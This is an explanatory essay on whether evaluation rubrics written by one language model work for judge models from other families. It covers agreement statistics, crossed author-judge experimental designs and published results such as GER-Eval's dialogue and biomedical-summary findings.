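# Do evaluation rubrics written by one language model work for judges from other model families?

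## Rubrics written by models, and what it means for them to transfer

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a teacher writes down what a good essay has to do so that two markers look for the same things. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) adopted rubrics because much of what these models write, such as a condolence letter or a summary of a court case, has no answer key that a program could check it against. Instead, another language model reads the text alongside a rubric and returns a score. Increasingly, a language model also writes the rubric, and it may come from a different company than the model that does the scoring. The scoring model may not apply the criteria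 the way the model that wrote them would have.

Some criteria leave more room for a difference than others. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write criteria for the replies of a chat assistant. One of them, "Creativity", covers the originality of a reply and whether it brings in new ideas or perspectives, on a scale from 1 (not creative) to 5 (highly creative). GPT-4o also instructed the judge to read the user's prompt and the reply, decide whether the reply contributes unique or inventive ideas, give a number, and explain it in one sentence. Only the two ends of the scale have a description, so the judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

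*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) uses the criterion "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg" as an illustration. An answer either passes or fails, and the judge has far less to decide than with "Creativity". The judge still has to decide some cases, since an answer might state the dose per kilogram and leave the user to multiply.

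These two criteria differ in two independent ways. "Creativity" is scored on a scale, while the dosage check is pass/fail and so, in Chen and colleagues' terms, settles "whether" and not "how much". "Creativity" is also general, because it fits any reply to any prompt, while the dosage check is instance-specific, because it makes sense only for one user's question. The other two combinations also exist. Skalnes and colleagues mention "include all relevant clinical facts", which is pass/fail but general, and which a judge can apply properly only with knowledge of those facts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that are scaled but instance-specific. Claude 4 Opus wrote a new seven-step scale for each user query, running from answers that strongly oppose some value to answers that strongly favour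 it.

Most rubrics hold several weighted criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for scoring with such rubrics, adds up the weights of the criteria that a text meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Negative weights act as penalties, and the result stays between 0 and 1. The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) has both positive and negative criteria. One rewards an answer for identifying norovirus as the likely cause, and another penalises it for wrongly suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. Suppose these criteria had weights of +5 and −4, and a third gave +3 for advice on drinking fluids. Suppose also that an answer names norovirus, omits the fluids, and remarks that a doctor might consider antibiotics. Using the same rubric on this same answer, a judge that counts the remark as a suggestion would give it (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125,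 while a judge that doesn't would give it 5 / 8, or 0.625.

### Author, judge, and the model under test

Such a score can involve up to three models: one that writes the rubric, a judge that applies it, and one whose text the judge scores. One model can do all three jobs, but in the experiments of Skalnes and colleagues each model does only one. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 write rubrics, GPT-5.6-Terra answers the medical questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judges the answers. People can also do one of these jobs. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which assesses the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, physicians supplied the criteria and GPT-4.1 gave the verdicts.

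Those physicians' criteria belong to HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations from OpenAI, and they show why someone would have a model write rubrics instead. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. Little of that work carries over to new conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 35,028 applied to only one conversation, so anyone who wants expert rubrics for another 5,000 conversations has to pay experts again.

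A model can write a rubric from the prompt alone or from a physician's answer, as in *LiveMedBench*. It can also use a pair of answers of which people preferred one. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues use such pairs to derive "hard rules", which the prompt states explicitly, and "principles", which are broader qualities that distinguish the better answer. If a prompt asks for a sentence in the negative form, the hard rule is that the sentence must be negative, and one of the principles is that it should keep its original grammatical structure.

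These pipelines hardly check whether their rubrics work for other judges. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tells the author model to write criteria that have clear pass/fail boundaries, are tied to the prompt, and avoid vague words such as "good" or "nice". Each criterion must also be "consistently judgeable across many responses", but there is no requirement that it be consistently judgeable across many judges. Liu and colleagues test their rubrics by judging with them, and keep a rubric only if it leads to the same verdicts that people gave. But the same model writes the rubric and runs the test, so a criterion that works because author and judge interpret it the same way would pass.

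### Where author and judge come apart

Benchmarks are one such place, because their makers publish the rubrics once and other people run them with whatever judge they choose. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader with its original prompt and settings. In the same month, Skalnes and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade against HealthBench criteria. The two sets of scores are comparable only if both judges apply the criteria in the same way.

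Training is the other, and probably the more consequential. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned high numbers. For mathematics and code a program can supply the number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the method to medicine and science questions without such a check by letting a judge score each answer against an instance-specific rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

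r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, cₖ the k-th criterion, wₖ its weight and s the score on that criterion. The formula has no symbol for the judge, but s is the judge's doing. Put a different model in that position and s can change while every cₖ stays the same, word for word. The model in training then learns from the new judge's reading of the criteria.

Cost is one reason to use different models as author and judge. Suppose a developer has 5,000 prompts with ten criteria each and samples eight answers per prompt. The author writes 5,000 rubrics once, while the judge returns 400,000 verdicts on every pass through the prompts. It therefore makes sense to pay for a strong author and use a cheaper judge. For this reason, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use judges as small as 1.7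 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The cheaper judge can also come from a different model family than the author. One of the comparison systems in *OpenRubrics* has GPT-4.1-Mini write the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite apply them.

Some developers instead train the rubric generator and the judge together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a generator and a judge that learn jointly to predict which of two answers people prefer. This may well produce a good pair, but it doesn't reward the generator for writing rubrics that work with other judges. It is hard to tell how common either arrangement is in commercial training. Shan and Shao find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but add that the developers only partly document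 these practices.

### Why model families might read the same words differently

A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama or Qwen. Its members typically share an architecture and much of their pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns language. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the term this way. It also describes inheritance, in which a developer fine-tunes another developer's model or trains a new one on another model's outputs. For example, Perplexity's Decider, one of the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), is a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B. Two judges with different brands can therefore be more closely related than their names suggest, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a rubric transfers between families.

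After pre-training, developers tune a model towards the answers they want, using human ratings, written principles, or other models' verdicts. Each developer does this differently, and the differences show when models interpret a written standard. Zhang and colleagues gave three judges from 2025 OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and asked whether particular answers complied. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. Two of the judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate the document's standard of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 found nothing wrong, since the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet held that deliberately leaving out well-established theories violated the standard.

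In another of the cases, Claude 4 Sonnet was the more lenient judge. It accepted an answer that explained, as an educational example, how a bank might assess the risk of a loan, while o3 objected that the answer gave financial advice without a disclaimer. The harsher judge varies between cases, so one cannot correct for the disagreement simply by treating Claude as harsher.

Single words can cause the same trouble. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the term "operational semantics" for how a model's behaviour changes when a given word appears in its instructions. The change can be quite different from what people expect. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced dishonest articles when told to make them "enthusiastic". A model might interpret the word more sensibly when judging than when writing. Still, rubrics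 are full of such words, and there is no obvious reason why every model family should attach the same behaviour to them.

A judge's knowledge and size also matter, and both can vary within a model family. A judge that doesn't know the right dose for a 50-kilogram adult can confirm little more than that an answer contains a number. Shan and Shao cite recent work suggesting that smaller judges may need more precise criteria, while larger ones can handle loose wording. If that is right, a rubric from a large model could fail with a small judge from its own family but work with a large judge from another family.

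### Three senses of transfer

When someone asks whether a rubric transfers, they may have any of three things in mind.

Consistency is the degree to which different judges, applying one rubric to the same texts, give the same scores or at least put the texts in the same order. A judge that always scores one point lower than another produces the same order but different scores. Siro and colleagues mean roughly this when they ask whether one model's rubric generalises to others. In the notation above, the experimenter keeps the criteria cₖ fixed, changes the judge, and observes s, without needing a human to supply the right score.

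Measuring usefulness does require human judgments, because a useful rubric is one that brings a judge's verdicts closer to those of people or experts. *RubricBench* (2026) uses the simplest design. It keeps the judge, its prompts and its settings fixed, and replaces the rubric the judge wrote itself with one that people wrote. The answer depends on the comparison, since a rubric borrowed from another model might be better than none but worse than one the judge could have written itself.

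Overlap is the extent to which two models, given the same task, write criteria for the same things. Skalnes and colleagues describe two usual ways of measuring it. Both compare a model's rubric with an expert's, but could also be used to compare rubrics from two models. In the first, a language model rates how similar each pair of criteria is in meaning. The second tests whether the two rubrics' scores correlate across a set of answers, which requires a judge to apply the rubrics. Skalnes and colleagues propose instead editing an answer until it passes every criterion in one rubric, then counting how many criteria in the other rubric it passes that it failed before the edits.

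An invented example shows how these can differ. Four summaries, A to D, report a council's vote on its budget. A has three figures but gives the wrong year for one. B is correct and has four figures. C is correct but has only one. D has three correct figures but doesn't mention the vote. The newspaper's editors accept B and C. Without a rubric, two judges, Q and R, each agree with the editors on two of the four summaries.

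A third model then writes a rubric with a single criterion, that the summary contains at least three figures from the article. Later the experimenter tries another criterion, "the summary is faithful to the article", which two authors happened to word identically. Q counts a summary as unfaithful if it omits the main event, while R does so only if it contains false statements.

| Summary | Editors | Q and R, "at least three figures" | Q, "faithful" | R, "faithful" |
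|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reject | pass | fail | fail |
| B | accept | pass | pass | pass |
| C | accept | fail | pass | pass |
| D | reject | pass | fail | pass |

With the rubric about figures, Q and R agree on all four summaries, but each matches the editors on only one, and the rubric has made both judges worse. With "faithful", the rubric writers overlap completely, yet the judges disagree about D. Even so, the rubric has helped both judges, since Q now matches the editors on all four summaries and R on three. An experimenter who measured only agreement between judges would keep the rubric about figures.

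## How consistency between judges is measured

Counting matches was enough to compare Q and R on the council summaries because each verdict was a pass or a fail. Comparing judges is more complicated when they score on a scale. Suppose judges A and B use the same rubric to score four texts out of 5. A gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, so B is one point more lenient on every text. The usual statistics for comparing judges give the following results.

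| Statistic | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | Do the judges put the texts in the same order? |
| Exact agreement | 0 | How often do they give a text the same score? |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Do two judges match more often than chance would produce? |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.28 | The same, for any number of judges |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.71 | Are scores for one text closer together than scores picked at random? |
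| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | What share of the variance comes from the texts, if strictness counts as error? |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | The same, if strictness doesn't count |

Someone who reported only the rank correlation could claim perfect transfer, and someone who reported only exact agreement could claim none at all.

### Working through the example

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank among that judge's scores. With n texts and no ties,

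ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. A and B rank the four texts identically, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of texts instead. If the judges agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, then τ = (C − D) / (C + D), which here is (6 − 0) / 6. A variant called τ-b corrects for ties, which are common on a five-point scale. *GenRubric* (2026) uses both Spearman's ρ and τ-b to compare the rankings that model-written and expert rubrics produce, because the two rubrics may have different score ranges.

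Rank correlation is the right choice for someone who only wants to pick the best answer, but it can mislead when there is a pass mark. If the mark is 3, judge A passes two of the four texts and judge B passes three.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each score:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

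Judge A gives each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, and judge B does the same with 2, 3, 4 and 5. They can match only on 2, 3 or 4, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 3 × (1/4 × 1/4), or 0.1875. They never agree, so pₒ is 0 and kappa is −0.1875 / 0.8125, or about −0.23. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula but can handle more than two judges. Its pₒ is the average share of judge pairs that agree on a text, and its pₑ is calculated from all the judges' scores pooled together. Here, 2, 3 and 4 each make up a quarter of the pooled scores, and 1 and 5 each make up an eighth, so pₑ is about 0.22 and Fleiss' kappa is −0.28.

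Both kappas treat a one-point difference the same as a larger one. This can affect the result substantially. For one criterion in Siro and colleagues' dialogue data, the ICC is 0.81 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.40. A weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, would be 0.71 in the example with squared differences as weights.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average distance between scores for the same text and Dₑ is the average distance between any two scores in the set. The experimenter chooses how to measure distance. With squared differences, Dₒ is 1 and Dₑ is 24/7, so alpha is 0.71. If the scores are treated as labels, so that 2 and 3 are as different as 2 and 5, the same eight numbers give an alpha of −0.12. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used. A practical advantage of alpha is that it can be calculated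 even when some scores are missing, for instance because a judge returned something that a program can't read.

The intraclass correlation splits each score into parts. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it as

xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + vᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, rᵢ is how far text i lies above or below it, cⱼ is the systematic bias of judge j (its strictness or leniency), and vᵢⱼ is everything else, including any tendency of one judge to like one text in particular. The two versions of the ICC in the table are

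ICC (absolute agreement) = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + σ²꜀ + σ²ᵥ)

ICC (consistency) = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ)

Estimating these variances requires three mean squares. In the example, the mean square between texts is 10/3, the mean square between judges is 2, and the leftover mean square is 0 because B's scores are always A's plus one. Dividing the mean square between texts by the number of judges gives σ²ᵣ = 1.67, and dividing the mean square between judges by the number of texts gives σ²꜀ = 0.5. The absolute-agreement ICC is then 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77, while the consistency ICC is 1.

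Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlations for both absolute agreement and consistency when they differ, since the gap indicates systematic bias. This is good advice for rubric transfer, because a rubric works much better if judges differ only in strictness than if they rank texts differently. A user can subtract a constant difference in strictness, and it doesn't affect which of two answers a judge scores higher.

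### Skewed verdicts and similar texts

Chance correction can also produce a very low score when judges agree on most texts. Suppose two judges apply a pass/fail criterion to 100 texts. Both pass the same 90, and each passes five of the remaining ten that the other fails. Raw agreement is 90%. But each judge passes 95% of the texts, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about −0.05. If the judges had agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

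Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Alternatives that avoid it include PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, and for two categories it equals 2pₒ − 1. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and so is less affected by skew. In the skewed example, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both, along with raw agreement, in place of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the familiar verbal grades for kappa to AC1.

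Still, the kappa of −0.05 partly reflects a real disagreement, since the two judges never failed the same text. If the criterion is meant to catch the few bad texts, as it often is in safety judging, then 90% agreement is a poor measure of how well it transfers, and the number of texts that both judges fail is a better one.

Rating scales have a similar problem when nearly every score is at the top. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave every issue a 5 on one dimension. They agreed completely, but kappa and the correlation are undefined because the scores don't vary. On another dimension of the same data, both statistics were −0.11.

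Raw percentages have the opposite fault, since they include agreement that would occur by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two OpenAI judges agreed on 76% of pairwise verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an exact match of 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the benchmark MT-Bench, also with a kappa of 0.51. The second percentage is nine points higher because chance agreement was higher, which works out at about 69%, compared with 51% for the first. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, the gap between exact match and kappa averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench but only 10.2 on another benchmark, RewardBench, so subtracting a fixed number of points from exact match would not give kappa.

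The ICC can also mislead, because it depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose the judges' errors have a variance of 0.25. If the texts' true quality has a variance of 1.0, the ICC is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. If the texts are all about equally good, with a variance of 0.05, the ICC is 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17, even though the judges' scores are as many points apart as before.

Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* how large this effect can be for KR-20, a related coefficient that measures whether the criteria on a checklist rank answers consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of checklist verdicts wrong. In simulations with that error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. On the real answers, it was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors.

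A lower ICC on one dataset than on another therefore doesn't show that a rubric transfers worse there, because the texts may just be more alike. Zhu asks researchers to report the spread of the texts next to any reliability figure. Reporting the average difference between two judges' scores, in scale points, would also help because it doesn't change with the texts' spread in this way.

### One judge or the panel's average

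Everything so far describes single judges. Many studies average several judges' scores, and the average is more reliable than its members because their separate errors partly cancel. If one judge has a reliability of ρ, the average of k judges has

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A single-judge ICC of 0.17 rises to 0.50 for the average of five judges and 0.80 for the average of twenty, even though the rubric and the judges are no better. High reliability for a panel's average is therefore weak evidence that its members interpret the rubric the same way. People who borrow a rubric usually plan to use it with one judge, so the single-judge ICC is the relevant figure.

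The formula seems to hold for language models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, grouped judges into small ensembles and compared the remaining disagreement with the predicted amount. The median ratio was 1.01.

The stability of one judge is also different from agreement between judges. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can return different scores for the same text. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. He also calculated an ICC in which the "raters" are repeated runs of one judge. This ICC can be close to 1 even when another judge disagrees about everything. Measured stability can also be false. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly stable.

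Repeated runs are useful in a transfer study as a baseline. If two runs of judge A differ from each other as much as a run of A differs from a run of B, the disagreement between A and B is not evidence that they interpret the rubric differently.

### Splitting the variance

An ICC combines all disagreement other than differences in strictness into one error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational tests, separates the sources of disagreement. In a G-study, the researcher has every judge score every text, using several wordings of the instructions and several runs, and then estimates how much each source contributes. A D-study then uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of judges, wordings or runs.

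*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three models score 120 invented requests from learners of English for an assignment extension. Each model scores each request five times under each of four wordings of one rubric, which makes 7,200 scores. The variance divides as follows.

| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 67.5% | Some texts score higher under every condition |
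| Text × judge | 9.5% | Judges rank the texts differently |
| Repeated runs | 6.7% | One judge's scores change from run to run |
| Judges | 4.8% | Some judges are stricter |
| Text × wording × judge | 4.5% | A wording changes one judge's ranking more than another's |
| Wordings | 3.3% | Some wordings lead to lower scores |
| Text × wording | 3.2% | Wordings change the ranking |
| Wording × judge | 0.5% | A wording makes some judges stricter than others |

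These percentages reflect the numbers that Kishore put into the simulation, so they say nothing about real judges. What the example does show is how a careful researcher could go wrong. Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of one judge with one wording was about 0.93. But repeated runs share any quirk of the judge or the wording, and the alpha counts these quirks as real differences between texts. Once they count as error, the reliability of a single score for ranking texts is

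texts / (texts + text × judge + text × wording + text × wording × judge + runs)

which is 67.5 / 91.4, or 0.74. For absolute scores, the strictness of judges and wordings belongs in the denominator as well, and the figure drops to 0.67. Running the same judge five times raises the 0.74 only to 0.78, while using three judges once each raises it to 0.87.

The wordings compared in such a study must all keep the same criteria. Kishore points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Rubrics by different authors are also different instruments in this sense, so one can't average over them as if they were interchangeable wordings.

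The researcher also has to decide whether the judges are the only ones of interest or a sample from a larger population. With four wordings and three judges, reliability is 0.98 if only those three judges matter and 0.93 if they represent capable models in general. The lower figure applies to a claim that a rubric works for other model families, because that claim is about the larger population. Three judges are also too few to estimate the variance in strictness precisely. In Kishore's example, the estimate is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

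### Why more test items don't help

Adding test questions to an evaluation reduces noise that differs from question to question, but it doesn't correct a judge's general preference for one model's answers.

Anand makes this precise for benchmarks, where the aim is to compare models under test and not single texts. Let σ²ₛ be the variance between those models, σ²ₛᵢ the part of the variance that comes from models doing better on some questions than on others, and σ²ₛⱼ the part that comes from judges favouring different models. With nᵢ questions, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs, the error variance is

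σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where σ²ₛᵢⱼ covers cases in which a judge favours a model on particular questions and σ²ₑ is the noise between runs. The second term doesn't contain nᵢ. With one judge and an unlimited supply of questions, the other terms vanish and reliability approaches σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ). No number of questions can lift it above that ceiling.

Anand then measured the ceiling by having nine judges score the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5 under one general rubric. On MT-Bench questions the ceiling was 0.60, and it would have taken 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions. But the nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.80 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On the other three question sets, the ceiling was between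 0.83 and 0.93. A single judge is therefore often good enough, but this depends heavily on which judges count as candidates, which few papers specify.

The type of question the judge answers matters even more. When four judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each separately, the ceiling was 0.99. That is encouraging for rubrics used in pairwise comparisons, but the experiment involved only 11 systems, and an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Good agreement on pairwise verdicts also doesn't mean that the judges would agree on scores.

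*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar result for average safety scores on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. With three judges and 141 model responses, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Confidence intervals usually reflect only the number of items, so adding items narrows them even though the score still depends on one judge. In Messing's simulations, such intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

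### A design that separates author from judge

These statistics don't show whether a judge does better with a rubric it wrote itself. Testing that requires giving every author's rubrics to every judge, but many experiments vary only the author or only the judge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and measured preference accuracy, meaning how often it picked the response that people preferred. Gemini scored 75.9% with no rubric, 77.5% with rubrics by the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with rubrics by GPT-5, and 79.2% with its own. Qwen's rubrics closed slightly less than half the gap between using no rubric and using Gemini's own (1.6 of 3.3 points), although the paper reports more than half. The paper concludes that the structure of the rubric matters more than biases that author and judge share. Gemini's rubrics may have come first because Gemini interprets its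 own words best or because it writes better rubrics for any judge, and an experiment with only one judge can't separate these explanations.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested rubrics written by four models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the judge was least accurate with rubrics from GPT-4.1, which belongs to its own family. Its accuracy was 64.0% with those rubrics and 86.2% with rubrics from GLM-5.1. This doesn't prove that judges do worse with rubrics from their own family, since GPT-4.1 is the older model and may be worse at writing rubrics.

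Crossing authors and judges solves the problem. Take two models, A and B, and write AB for the result when A is the author and B the judge. The own-rubric advantage is

(AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

An invented example, in preference accuracy:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric by A | 81% | 73% |
| Rubric by B | 75% | 71% |

The advantage is (81 + 71 − 73 − 75) / 2, or 2 points. Testing only judge A would have shown that it does 6 points better with its own rubric than with B's, while testing only judge B would have shown that it does 2 points worse with its own than with A's. Both results include the 2-point advantage, but A is also the better author by 4 points, which raises the first result and lowers the second. The formula adds A's skill as an author once (in AA) and subtracts it once (in AB), so it cancels. A's skill as a judge cancels in the same way.

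A regression can do the same with more than two models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses one to test whether judges favour material they selected, with separate terms for each judge's strictness and the quality of each selector's choices. Replacing the selector with the rubric author in that regression would give the own-rubric advantage.

The crossed table needs two controls. One is a human-written rubric that every judge also applies. If two judges disagree just as much with it as with the model-written rubrics, model authorship probably isn't the cause. The other control is to have each judge work without a rubric. If judge A in the example reaches 74% without one and judge B reaches 68%, then B's rubric raises A's result by only one point, while A's rubric raises B's by five. *RubricBench* has both controls but combines them with rubrics that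 each judge wrote for itself, so it can't measure transfer between models.

Measuring consistency also requires a control without a rubric, because judges may agree for reasons unrelated to the criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight medical answers once with a rubric and once on general quality. The two rankings put a pair of answers in the same order 91.5% of the time. If most verdicts would be the same without the rubric, high agreement under a shared rubric is weak evidence that the judges understand it alike. The choice of statistic also matters. The two complete rankings were identical in only 16.1% of cases, but eight answers form 28 pairs, and a single reversed pair makes two rankings differ.

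A clean test would also need many test pairs. With accuracies around 75% and 1,000 test pairs per cell, the standard error of the own-rubric advantage is about 1.4 points if the errors in the four cells are independent, so the two-point advantage in the example could easily be noise. Using the same test pairs in all four cells should reduce the standard error somewhat. Each model should also write several rubrics for the same task, because its rubrics may differ and one unusually good rubric could be mistaken for evidence that the model generally writes good ones. Finally, a study of model families needs at least two models from each family. With only one, it couldn't show whether a judge's advantage with its own rubric is peculiar to that model or extends to rubrics from other models in its family.

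## The direct experiment: rubrics by GPT-4o and Llama applied by five models

The simplest way to test whether a rubric transfers is to give it to several other models and compare their scores. Siro and colleagues did this in early 2026 with a procedure called GER-Eval (Generating Evaluation Rubrics for Evaluation). GPT-4o and Llama wrote the rubrics, and five models applied them: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. These judges come from four developers, so only the two GPT models share a family. All five date from 2024, and more recent models may apply rubrics differently.

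### From task description to score

GER-Eval starts with a description of the task, which the researchers took from the paper behind each dataset. A model reads it and lists the criteria it would use, each with a name, a description and a scale. The same model then writes scoring instructions for each criterion. Finally, a judge receives the task, one criterion with its instructions, and one text, and returns its reasoning and a score. When a model's output didn't have the required format, the researchers prompted the model again up to three times, then discarded the output if the format was still wrong.

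The researchers varied how much information the models received. Some prompts gave the rubric-writing model only the task description. Others added sample contexts, such as a news article or the start of a dialogue, and still others paired each context with one good and one bad output. The judges scored outputs using either the rubric alone or the rubric and a few scored examples.

The researchers used 50 texts from each of four datasets. USR contains replies in open-ended conversations, HelpSteer2 contains answers by chat assistants, SummEval contains summaries of news articles, and SumPubMed contains summaries of biomedical papers. Each dataset has its own human-written criteria and human scores on those criteria.

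Each of the five models wrote one rubric for each of the four datasets under each of the three kinds of prompt, for a total of 60 rubrics with 356 criteria. The rubrics look much alike on the surface. "Relevance" occurs 55 times, "Coherence" 35 times and "Accuracy" 30 times, and the eight most common names account for two thirds of all criteria. Dozens of names occur only once, but many are near-synonyms, such as "Grammatical Accuracy" and "Grammar and Mechanics".

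To measure overlap with the human rubrics, Siro and colleagues had GPT-4o label each criterion with the human criteria it covered, if any. Averaged over the five models, and over prompts with and without examples, 86% of the distinct criteria for USR and 88% for HelpSteer2 matched something in the human rubric, but only 68% for SumPubMed and 55% for SummEval. The researchers say SumPubMed has the lowest overlap and attribute this to its specialised terminology, but in their results the overlap is lower for SummEval, which consists of ordinary news.

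The transfer test is much narrower than the rest of the study, covering only rubrics by GPT-4o and Llama and only USR and SumPubMed. The criteria match those that the two models wrote with examples in the prompt. The model that wrote each rubric also appears, from the description, to be one of the five judges. Only four of the ten pairs of judges include that model, so the results mostly reflect how well the other judges agree with each other.

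### High agreement on dialogue, almost none on biomedical summaries

On USR, the judges agreed fairly well with either rubric.

| Author | Criterion (USR) | ICC | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fluency | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Llama | Coherence | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Engagement | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Llama | Contextual understanding | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Llama | Relevance | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Depth | 0.78 | 0.59 |
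| GPT-4o | Coherence | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | Engagement | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | Politeness | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Relevance | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | Humor | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | Creativity | 0.40 | 0.39 |

On SumPubMed, agreement was close to zero.

| Author | Criterion (SumPubMed) | ICC | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Completeness | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Llama | Depth | 0.13 | −0.02 |
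| Llama | Accuracy | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama | Coherence | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama | Relevance | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama | Contextual understanding | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Llama | Clarity | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Relevance | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | Engagement | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o | Coverage | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | Clarity | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Conciseness | 0.02 | −0.06 |
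| GPT-4o | Terminology use | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Siro and colleagues conclude that rubrics transfer well between models in conversation, where models judge replies by similar standards, but not in specialist domains, where scoring depends on facts and terminology. They also conclude that training data and alignment give each model its own "evaluation dialect", which other models interpret poorly.

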